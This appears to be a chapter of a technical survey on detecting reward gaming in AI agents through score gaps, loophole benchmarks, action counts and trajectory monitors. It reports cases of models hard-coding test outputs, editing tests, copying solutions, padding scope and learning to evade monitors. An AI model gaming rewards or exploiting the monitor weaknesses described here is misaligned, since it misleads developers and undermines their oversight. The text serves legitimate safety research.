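However, someone has to know which actions to block, and a filter that searches commands for dangerous words has the same gaps as a rule that penalises those words. Permissions are more dependable. If the agent's database account can't delete records, it doesn't matter how the command is written. Blocks suit actions that would cause irreversible harm, but action costs are enough for wasteful ones, since an occasional unnecessary action is acceptable. The agent also needs a way to report when a block removes the only way to finish a task.

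## Metrics from scores and action counts that reveal reward gaming

Action costs and blocks only work against behaviour the designer expected. To find gaming that nobody expected, designers can compare scores and count actions during training. Any of these metrics can also change without gaming, so an odd value is a reason to read the trajectories behind it.

### The score gap

The score gap is an agent's score on the grader it trains on minus its score on an independent check that never affects its reward. For the bill-splitting task, the check could be a test suite by a different programmer or an expert's review of some of the repairs. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the check was the gold reward, and the gap widened as the policy moved away from its starting point.

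Suppose the training score rises from 50% to 82% while the check rises from 46% to 61%, so the gap between them grows from 4 points to 21. The agent has improved by 15 points on the check, but anyone watching only the training score would think it had improved by 32.

An honest agent also shows some gap. If the check contains more unusual bills than the training tests, every agent will score lower on it, even before training. Subtracting the first gap from the last removes most of this difference in difficulty, because most of it is there from the start. The gap's growth of 17 points is therefore a better sign of gaming than the final gap of 21 points.

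Growth can have innocent causes too. If the check uses different tasks, an agent that has practised the training tasks will do better on those without exploiting anything. Running both graders on the same attempts avoids this problem, because practice then raises both scores. It also shows where the graders disagree. For 100 attempts at the end of training, the results might be:

| | Passes the check | Fails the check |
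|---|---|---|
| Passes the training grader | 58 | 24 |
| Fails the training grader | 3 | 15 |

The gap is 24 − 3 = 21 points. The 24 attempts that pass only the training grader are the ones to read first. They may include exploits, genuine repairs with a bug that the training tests miss, and correct repairs that a faulty check rejects.

Chance also affects the gap. If each of the four scores comes from its own sample of 200 attempts, the growth in the gap has a margin of error of about 13 points at 95% confidence, so growth of 17 points exceeds the margin. With 100 attempts per score, the margin is about 18 points, and the same growth could be noise.

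The gap between the two scores does not reveal an exploit that works on both graders. For example, an agent that finds the published fix online and copies it passes every test in both suites. The gap is also zero for an agent that fails every test, so developers should look at the two scores as well as the difference.

### Gaps in long programming tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately. The hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test might need all three in a single query. The written task required such combinations to work, and a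 reference program passed both sets of tests.

The agents included OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models. Almost all scored nearly full marks on the visible tests, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Large gaps were more common in longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The fit was loose (R² = 0.21), so length alone poorly predicts the gap in any one task.

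The clearest exploit came from GPT-5.2-Codex, on a task to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program and returned the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it chose the lookup table.

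Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but a programmer who honestly tried and failed to connect the parts would leave the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, but lack of skill explains this at least as well as a greater willingness to cheat.

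One experiment helps separate the two explanations. If an agent has the skill but lacks feedback, showing it tests of combined features should narrow the gap. On the database task, the gap did fall, from 35 points to 9. But it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others, which suggests that the agents found the combinations too hard. Letting agents refine their programs for longer didn't reliably close the gap either.

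### Passes on tasks with no honest solution

The pass rate on impossible tasks is the number of passes divided by the number of impossible tasks. Lack of skill can't explain a pass on one of these tasks. An honest agent should score zero, so unlike the score gap, this metric needs no earlier measurement for comparison.

Zhong and colleagues built the ImpossibleBench tasks by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter existing tests, either changing one expected value or adding a second test that contradicted the first. On the software-project tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with a changed value and 54% of those with a contradictory test.

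An honest agent can still pass if the altered test happens to accept correct work. The researchers therefore ran each altered test on the original programmer's fix and on an unchanged program, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the versions with a changed value and 3.4% of those with a contradiction. They couldn't do the same for the algorithmic problems, which came without standard solutions. GPT-5 passed 3 of 103 tasks (2.9%) on the changed-value version of those problems, and faulty tasks could explain all three passes. When the researchers hid the tests, a few attempts still passed, mostly because the agents had written code that allowed for unexpected requirements.

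The pass rate also depends on what else the agent can do. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. When agents could stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These rates don't measure how often the same models cheat in everyday work, where an honest solution usually exists.

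### Planted loopholes

Designers can also leave the task solvable, add a loophole whose use a program can detect, and measure the share of runs in which the agent uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. They gave the agent a simulated file system alongside each game and planted up to two of four loopholes in it: a file containing the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file with the opponent's instructions, and a file that let the agent add text to what the opponent reads.

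A program records every file the agent opens and every use of the bug, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions to calculate the rate. Twelve models each played five sets of three games in every environment. These are the shares of sets in which five of the models used a loophole at least once:

| Model | Solution file | Bug in the game | Reading opponent's instructions | Adding text for the opponent | Average |
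|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

Of the twelve models, GPT-5.4 had the lowest average and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, but the order changes from column to column, so a test with only one kind of loophole would have given a misleading ranking.

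The rates also depend on the number of games in a set. A model that used a loophole in 5% of games, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 14% of three-game sets and 40% of ten-game sets.

An agent can be flagged without trying to cheat. The instructions told it to follow the rules of the game but didn't forbid opening other files, so it might open the solution file out of curiosity. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the bug lets a player put a larger disc on a smaller one, which a weak model might do by mistake. To test whether accidents were a likely explanation, Roth and colleagues had three models play ten consecutive games of Wordle with memory of the earlier ones. A model that had opened the solution file once almost always did so again, which curiosity alone doesn't explain well.

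They also report how often each model wins the games in which it uses no loophole. This rate is meant to measure honest skill, but it can overstate the skill of a model that cheats only when a game is hard. Suppose a model wins 9 of 10 easy games honestly and uses a loophole in all 10 hard ones. Its honest win rate is 90%, even if it couldn't have won any of the hard games honestly.

In a separate experiment, telling the models not to cheat reduced the rates, but not to zero. The effect was even weaker in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven leading agents gamed the task in 57.1% of runs, and prompts that drew attention to the validity of the results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The benchmark covers three kinds of shortcut in artificial data tables, so the high rate may not apply to real research.

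### Shortcuts in ordinary test set-ups

Thaman (2026) did not deliberately add loopholes to the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The tasks follow a common practice in agent testing of leaving grading scripts and related files where the agent can read them. The benchmark applies fixed rules to the record of each run to look for signs of an exploit. In one task, the agent has to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 instead found a file with the answers already extracted and copied them in two tool calls.

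The thirteen models date from 2024 and 2025. Thaman tested each on standard tasks and on harder versions with the same shortcuts but more honest work to do. The exploit rates for six of them were:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
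| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Success rates did not reveal this, since o3 succeeded 87.9% of the time on the standard tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 88.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but less reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. The two models also differ in other parts of their later training, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference in exploit rates.

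Restricting file access, checking each step and protecting the grading scripts reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The exploit rate therefore depends on the environment as well as the model, so developers should keep the environment the same when tracking it over time.

The studies disagree about whether models cheat more when tasks are harder. Thaman found that all thirteen models cheated more often when honest work became harder, and Roth and colleagues mostly found the same in their games. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. The likely reason is that honest work fails at every level of difficulty in their benchmark, while cheating takes more effort in a complicated project because the agent still has to understand the code.

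### How much a clean record proves

An exploit rate of 0% doesn't show that an agent never games its reward. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no exploits in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 300 runs show no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent would produce about 10,000 exploits in a million training attempts, and training would strengthen the ones that earned a high reward. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without an exploit. Thaman's runs cost between $5 and $50 each, so 3,000 would cost $15,000 to $150,000 per model.

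The formula assumes independent runs. Thaman uses a slightly stricter formula to give an upper limit of 1.3% on the exploit rate for the two Claude models with no exploits on standard tasks. That limit fits about 275 observations, which would be 35 chains of tasks and 240 single steps from 40 task instances. Steps from the same instance share files and shortcuts, so a model that ignores a shortcut in one step will probably ignore it in the next. The 240 steps then provide less evidence than 240 separate tasks would, and the true limit is higher than 1.3%.

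Small samples also make rankings unreliable. In Roth and colleagues' benchmark, each model's rate comes from 25 sets on the five games with a planted bug. GPT-5.4's 28% is 7 sets out of 25, which is compatible with a true rate from 12% to 49%. That range includes the rates of nine of the other eleven models.

The program that detects exploits must also be tested on enough runs. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. With a sample of only 50, however, the rules could still have missed exploits in up to 5.8% of unflagged runs. More than nine in ten runs were unflagged, so the rules could have missed almost as many exploits as they caught. Thaman therefore describes the exploit rates as lower bounds.

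### Counting what the agent does

Action counts don't require a second grader, because the training system already records every action. Four of them are useful for finding padding and shortcuts:

| Metric | How to compute it | Suspicious pattern | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per success | Average number of actions in attempts that pass | A rise on the same tasks (padding) or a sudden drop (a shortcut) | More careful work, or a better method |
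| Share of actions that change nothing | Actions that leave the task's files and data as they were, divided by all actions | A rise without better results on the independent check | Reading files and running tests |
| Repetition rate | Actions identical to an earlier one, with no change to the files or data in between, divided by all actions | A steady rise during training | Waiting for a server, or rerunning an unreliable test |
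| Step reward in failed attempts | Average total step reward in attempts that fail | A rise while the success rate stays flat | Partial progress on hard tasks |

Comparisons of actions per success must use the same solved tasks each time. Suppose easy tasks take 10 actions and hard ones take 40. An agent that solves 80 easy tasks and 10 hard ones averages 13.3 actions per success. If it later solves the same 80 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, the average rises to 20, although it takes no more actions on any task than before.

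The share of actions that change nothing can be high even in good work. Suppose an agent makes 4 edits, reads 6 files and runs the tests 3 times, each time after an edit. Nine of its 13 actions (69%) change nothing. If it then rereads 5 of the files and reruns the tests twice without editing anything, that share rises only to 80%. The repetition rate rises from 0% to 35%, so it is a much clearer sign of this kind of padding. However, the repetition rate would miss an agent that pads by reading fifty different irrelevant files, which the share of actions that change nothing would detect.

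Step reward in failed attempts shows whether an agent can score well without doing the task. If failed attempts earn more than successful ones, as in the earlier example with a step reward of 0.1 per action, the designer should look for a loop of actions that the agent can repeat to collect reward before training further.

There is little direct evidence on how well these counts detect gaming. The best evidence comes from Wang, Friedland and colleagues, whose agent repeated itself more and solved fewer bugs when they left out the penalty for empty commands. Their comparison doesn't show what repetition rate should cause concern.

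### Sudden changes in behaviour

Tracking these metrics over time helps most when gaming develops gradually, but gaming can also appear abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of different abilities in four kinds of simulated environment. In one, the agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of traffic instead of the average journey time. Smaller neural networks let other cars merge, but networks above a certain size learned to stop a car on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then moved quickly while the cars behind the stopped car waited, so the reward rose and the true objective fell sharply. A small, stable score gap in one generation of agents is therefore weak evidence that the gap will stay small in a more capable generation.

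The same paper proposed detecting such changes by giving an agent and an earlier, trusted policy the same situations and measuring how much their probabilities for each action differ. None of the simple detectors the researchers tried worked well on every task. The method can also flag an agent that has honestly improved, because that agent will act differently from the trusted policy too.

### A study with six detectors

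Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined several of these ideas. They collected 15,247 training episodes from Atari games, simulated robots, grids and specially designed environments, using five learning algorithms. None of the agents was a language model. Their six detectors looked for:

- an unusual ratio of training reward to true reward
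- abnormal patterns in the rewards, such as sudden jumps
- a fall of more than 0.5 in the correlation between training reward and true reward, measured over 50 steps
- unusual sequences of actions
- scores far outside the normal range
- unauthorised changes to the reward calculation

For action sequences, the detector learns from normal episodes how likely each action is given the previous two. It then calculates a new episode's perplexity, which rises as the actions become harder to predict, and flags the episode if its perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the average for normal episodes. A new and better strategy would also raise perplexity. Repetitive padding may lower it, because repeated actions are easy to predict.

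The study reports a precision of 78.4% (the share of flagged episodes that contained gaming) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of gaming episodes that the detectors flagged). These figures come only from the 2,156 episodes that three experts labelled. For the other 13,091, the researchers counted an episode as gaming if at least three of the detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and don't use those episodes to measure accuracy. They also used the expert-labelled episodes to choose the detectors' thresholds. They say they held out whole combinations of environment and algorithm for testing, but they give results for all 2,156 episodes, so it is unclear how separate the tuning and testing were.

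Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. The overall score for separating gaming from normal episodes (the area under the ROC curve) is 0.808 in one place and 0.863 in another. The paper also reports that gaming usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800 of training, but its episodes average only about 20 per run across 750 runs (15 environments, 5 algorithms and 10 repetitions).

Even if the accuracy figures are right, precision would be much lower where gaming is rare. The experts found gaming in 21.3% of their episodes. Combined with the reported precision and recall, this implies that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of normal episodes. If only 100 of 10,000 episodes contained gaming, the detectors would catch about 82 of them and raise about 600 false alarms, so only 12% of the flagged episodes would contain gaming.

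With all six detectors, F1, the combined score for precision and recall, was 0.800. Removing either one of the two detectors that compare training reward with true reward lowered it to about 0.76. Removing any one of the other four, including the one for action sequences, lowered it by at most 0.013. Most of the information that other detectors could not replace therefore came from a version of the score gap, which requires a measure of the true objective. For most real tasks, designers have such a measure only for a sample of attempts.

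### When a metric becomes part of the reward

A designer who finds a useful metric may want to add it to the reward. This can improve the agent, but it makes the metric less informative. Suppose 90% of gaming attempts contain repeated commands. Measuring the repetition rate would at first help to find those attempts. If the designer penalises repetition, the other 10% earn more reward than the repetitive ones, so training reinforces them. Eventually the agent may game the reward just as often with a repetition rate near zero. Cheng and colleagues saw the start of this when they withheld the reward from repetitive solutions and their policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detection program missed.

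The same applies to action penalties. Once the reward penalises each command, a fall in commands per success may mean that the agent is bundling several commands into one, not that it is issuing fewer unnecessary ones. Computing time per success can still distinguish the two, as long as the designer doesn't also penalise computing time.

A metric can become less useful for detecting reward gaming even if it never enters the reward. In the compiler task, Zhao and colleagues didn't train the model, but the search program chose among the model's attempts by their visible test scores and picked the lookup table. Developers make a similar choice when they save many copies of an agent during training and keep the one with the smallest score gap. The more often they choose this way, the more likely they are to select a copy whose exploits the gap doesn't reveal. They can reserve another set of tests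 for the final copy only, and replace it after using its results to change the agent.

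## Monitors that read the agent's actions and reasoning

Designers can infer from a widening score gap that some attempts are suspect, but finding out what the agent did requires reading the trajectories. Training produces far too many for people to read, so developers use monitors, which are programs or models that read each trajectory and flag suspected reward gaming.

### From a trajectory to a flag

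A monitor needs the task description, because deleting a file may be correct in one task and sabotage in another. It usually also gets a log of the agent's actions and their results. Some monitors get the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted, or a list of state changes, such as which tests the agent edited. The monitor may be a set of fixed rules, a language model, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the agent's activations (the numbers its neural network computes as it writes).

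Most monitors return a suspicion score, often between 0 and 1, and a language model can add a short explanation. Runs that score above a set threshold are flagged. Suppose a monitor gives three gamed runs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and four honest runs 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the gamed runs and one of the honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all three gamed runs but flags two honest ones.

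At the higher threshold, the monitor catches two of the three gamed runs, so its recall (also called the true-positive rate) is 2/3. Two of its three flags are correct, so its precision is also 2/3. It flags one of the four honest runs, so its false-positive rate is 1/4.

All of these depend on the threshold, so researchers often compare monitors by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen gamed run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. In the example, the gamed run scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

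### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision falls when gaming is rare, as it would for the detectors of Shihab and colleagues. To calculate it for any monitor, let π be the share of runs in which the agent games the task, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose the agent games its reward in 1% of 10,000 runs, and the monitor flags 90% of the gamed runs and 5% of the honest ones. It then flags 90 gamed runs and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

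Catching all 100 gamed runs would raise precision only to 17%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 48%.

A second monitor can recheck the flagged runs. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 81 of the 90 gamed runs and about 25 of the 495 honest ones, which raises precision to 77%. But two language models often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement may be much smaller. People can recheck the flagged runs too, although Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which is easier to do when most warnings are false.

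### Telling manipulation from honest failure

A monitor can misclassify honest failure as manipulation, as the score gap can. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether monitors can distinguish the two.

In this test, the agent receives fictional orders and delivery records. For each required order, it must record the outcome and the quantity delivered, and cite the records that support them. Its visible score is the share of orders on its own list that it has marked complete. Two tools are deliberately too permissive. One lets the agent remove required orders from the list, and the other lets it mark an order complete without doing the work. A private check measures how many required orders the agent handled correctly.

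Three scripted runs, each with six required orders, have the same visible score and the same true progress:

| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Score after undoing any manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, with two wrong quantities and one entry missing evidence | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Did three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Did three orders and removed the other three from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

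To label a run, Kezendirane replays its actions, undoes any manipulation in the final state and recalculates the score. If the score falls, the manipulation had inflated it. The labels describe only behaviour, so they can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

The main test used 60 runs by an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The agent attempted one of the two exploits in 14 runs, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in 9. Kezendirane excluded the other two. The monitors were two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They read each run under three conditions: with only the task and the agent's final report, with the full action log added, and with a list of state changes added as well.

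One prompt told the monitor that only the two known exploits count as manipulation. Another defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress, and gave the two exploits as examples. With the state changes included and a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| Monitor | Prompt | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Two exploits only | 2 of 14 | 4 of 35 | 0.57 |
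| Llama 3B | Effect on the score | 0 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | Two exploits only | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B | Effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini | Two exploits only | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.84 |
| Gemini | Effect on the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | None | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |

The AUC compares the exploit attempts with the 29 honest failures whose visible score exceeded their true progress.

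Changing the 8B model's prompt mostly replaced missed exploits with false alarms. Gemini was better at telling exploit attempts from other runs. It had also completed 9 of 10 trial tasks as an agent, while the 8B model completed 2, so being able to do a task may help a model monitor it. But the two models differ in many other ways, and with only 14 exploit attempts, the 95% interval for Gemini's AUC of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The fixed rules did best, but they define the two exploits the same way the labels do.

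Gemini's results also illustrate the base-rate problem. With the effect prompt, it caught 64% of the exploit attempts and flagged 1 of the 44 honest runs. At those rates, if agents gamed 1% of runs, about 22% of its flags would be correct.

Giving the monitors more evidence did not reliably help. When Kezendirane added the state changes to the action log, Gemini with the effect prompt caught 9 exploit attempts instead of 11. The 8B model with the other prompt caught 13 instead of 10 but flagged twice as many honest failures.

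A larger set of runs suggests that the 8B model was not reacting to inflated scores. Given state changes and the prompt that named the two exploits, it flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. In nearly all of those failures, the visible score was below the agent's true progress, because the agent had done correct work without marking it complete.

### Scope padding, which no prompt named

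Kezendirane held back one exploit, scope padding, from every prompt and the fixed rules. Suppose the agent has finished two of four required orders, so its visible score is 2/4 = 0.5. If it adds two unrequired orders and completes them correctly, the score rises to 4/6 = 0.67, although two required orders are still unfinished.

After a first test with 5 scripted runs of this kind, Kezendirane scripted 25 more, along with 25 honest failures that had as many unfinished required orders. Gemini flagged none of the padded runs with either prompt, with or without the state changes. It mentioned the extra work in 82 of its 100 explanations but treated the runs as merely incomplete, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. When it read the action log with that prompt, it flagged 7 of the 25 honest failures, so a reviewer who relied on its flags would have looked only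 at honest failures.

Given the action log, the 8B model flagged all 25 padded runs and none of the honest failures. But every explanation it produced wrongly described the agent as having removed required orders from the list. The model was probably reacting to any change in the list. Its flags were useful here, but a reviewer who checked the explanations against the log might have dismissed the flags. With the state changes added, the model also flagged 15 of the honest failures.

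Kezendirane suggests asking the monitor to recalculate the score without the questionable actions, but didn't test this. All the padded runs came from one script, so other kinds of padding might be easier or harder to recognise.

These error rates also apply only if the monitor receives every action. Kezendirane cites an exercise in which METR tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found that actions can fail to reach the monitor.

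### Shortcuts in coding agents

*The Verification Horizon*, by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes what monitoring can reveal on realistic software tasks. The team builds the tasks from programmers' changes to public projects and grades the agent's repair with a test suite. The tests check only the final files, so they can't distinguish an agent that worked out the repair from one that copied it.

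The team had already hardened the environment by closing known loopholes. It removed later changes from each project's version history, since these could contain the repair, and switched off the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then looked for seven behaviours in attempts by a model called Qwen-Turbo, which passed 60.0% of the time overall:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present |
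|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the repair | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a patch by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test settings or the selection of tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for information about the repair online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

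The five behaviours that rely on weaknesses in the environment had below-average pass rates. The team credits the hardening for this, but gives no comparable figures from before it. The rates could also be low because agents turn to these behaviours when a task is hard. Some attempts still succeeded by retrieving a finished solution. These made up about 3% of all attempts, or roughly one in twenty of the attempts that passed.

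Training can still reinforce behaviours with below-average pass rates. For example, attempts that fitted code to the visible tests accounted for about a quarter of all passes.

Not all of these attempts were gaming. In one example listed as a change to the tests, the agent had been told to leave the tests alone and added a separate file to reproduce the bug. The file could contaminate the grading, but adding one is also normal debugging. The shares therefore measure how often the agent did something that warrants inspection.

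Hardening can't remove every shortcut, because some depend on where the agent looks for information. The team therefore added a monitor while training a Qwen-Turbo model. The monitor records commands, network access, edits and the final patch, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. A match triggers a penalty. After each stretch of training, another model reviews a sample of attempts, mainly those that passed or that triggered the monitor. New shortcuts that recur go on the list for the next stretch.

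The team used three versions of SWE-bench to compare the resulting model with one trained without the monitor. A clean pass is one that the monitor doesn't flag.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor in training | Flagged passes, no monitor in training | Clean passes, monitor in training | Flagged passes, monitor in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 41.4% | 65.0% | 0.7% |
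| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 23.8% | 66.3% | 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 20.6% | 50.3% | 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% | 28.6% | 60.5% | 0.6% |

The average pass rate, counting both clean and flagged passes, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A developer who watched only the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. In the run without a monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while clean passes declined sharply.

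The main weakness of this comparison is that the same monitor set the penalties and measured the results. If the model had learned a shortcut that was missing from the list, passes that used it would count as clean. An independent check for shortcuts would help with this. The comparison may also exaggerate the gain in skill, because the model trained without a monitor might have solved some of the flagged tasks without shortcuts if they had been unavailable. Running both models without access to the shortcuts would help test this.

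### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

The Qwen team penalised flagged behaviour, but a developer can also discard flagged attempts so that the agent learns nothing from them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared these options by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, without written reasoning. Their main environment consists of programming problems with a loophole that lets the model's answer replace the function that runs the tests. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the data in a different order each time.

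A penalty has to make gaming less profitable than honest work. Suppose gaming always passes and earns R, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability p. If the monitor subtracts λ for each flag, gaming earns R − λt on average and honest work earns pR − λf. Honest work is the better choice if

λ(t − f) > (1 − p)R.

In the programming environment, R and the standard penalty were both 3, and the model solved about 35% of problems when gaming began to spread. For honest work to earn more than gaming, the monitor's true-positive rate therefore had to exceed its false-positive rate by more than 0.65. The difference is 0.8 for a monitor that correctly classifies 90% of gaming attempts and 90% of honest ones. Wong and colleagues calculate that gaming then earns an average reward of 0.8 and honest work about 1.25, including 0.5 for code that compiles.

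The real monitors fell short even before training. The probe caught 51% of gamed attempts and flagged 9.6% of the other attempts, a difference of 0.41. The main judging model, Qwen3 235B, caught 67% and flagged 3.5%, a difference of about 0.64. When either monitor was used as a penalty in training, most runs still ended in gaming, and the final models solved far fewer problems than models trained without the loophole.

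Low accuracy was only part of the reason. The researchers also simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping 10% or 30% of them at random. These simulated monitors suppressed gaming as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Random mistakes contain no pattern for a model to learn, whereas a real monitor tends to repeat the same mistakes, and training reinforces the gaming attempts it misses.

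More capable judges held up better. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B, although the two judges were about equally accurate before training. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

A different judge offers limited protection once the agent has adapted to the one used in training. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against dropped by 30% to 34%. A second monitor held back for checking may therefore miss many of the same attempts.

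Larger penalties suppressed gaming more effectively but also strengthened the model's incentive to adapt to the monitor. When the penalty was proportional to the suspicion score and had double the usual weight, 40% of runs degenerated until nearly all the model's answers were wrong. As with an excessive action cost, the penalty outweighed the reward for doing the task.

Discarding flagged attempts gives the agent less information about the monitor than penalising them does. Discarding prevented the model's activations from shifting in ways that lowered the probe's scores, but some runs still learned to game the task through exploits that the probe missed from the start. Discarding had no advantage over penalties when the monitor was the judging model.

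An earlier report by the same researchers, *Steering RL Training* (2025), tested both penalising and discarding flagged attempts, using a monitor that was always right. Penalties reduced gaming to about zero. Discarding left it at 0.9% and slowly rising, perhaps because it doesn't discourage related behaviour that the monitor doesn't flag. With imperfect monitors, penalties prevented gaming more often, while discarding preserved slightly more programming ability, by 2.3 percentage points at equal accuracy. In one run, the monitor discarded more than half the attempts, so the few gamed attempts it missed strongly influenced training. These results come from only three runs of each kind.

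Easier training problems also reduced gaming, because they raise p and so make honest work depend less on the monitor. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest problem set ended in gaming, compared with 60% on the easiest set.

### Applying the lessons to other tasks

Wong and colleagues then combined several changes in two other environments. They lowered the threshold to catch more gaming, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge with penalties or a probe that discarded attempts.

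In the first environment, the model answers medical questions, some of which suggest a wrong diagnosis, and earns partial credit for agreeing with the patient. Compared with training without a monitor, the improved judge reduced wrongful agreement by 23.2 percentage points and the improved probe by 22.4 points. Both brought it to the level of training without the loophole. The probe reduced the share of correct answers by 1.2 points, while the judge did not change it.

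In a separate test, that probe caught 75% of gamed answers but also wrongly flagged 48% of honest ones. Such a monitor would be almost useless for selecting runs for people to read. In training, though, a developer who discards an honest attempt loses only some data, and so can accept many more false alarms to catch more gaming.

In the second environment, the model writes short biographies, and the reward gives so much weight to detail that the model can score higher by inventing facts. The improved judge reduced gaming by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. On average, a fact-checking model could confirm 11% of a biography's claims after training without a monitor, 32% after training with the improved judge and 49% after training without the loophole. The judge therefore stopped the extreme cases, but removing the loophole made the biographies more accurate.

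### Monitoring written reasoning

A monitor can recognise some gaming mainly from what the agent writes before it acts. In one attempt that the Qwen team reviewed, the agent considered whether the grader would supply its own tests while deciding whether to restore a test file. The edit alone wouldn't have shown that the agent was thinking about the grader.

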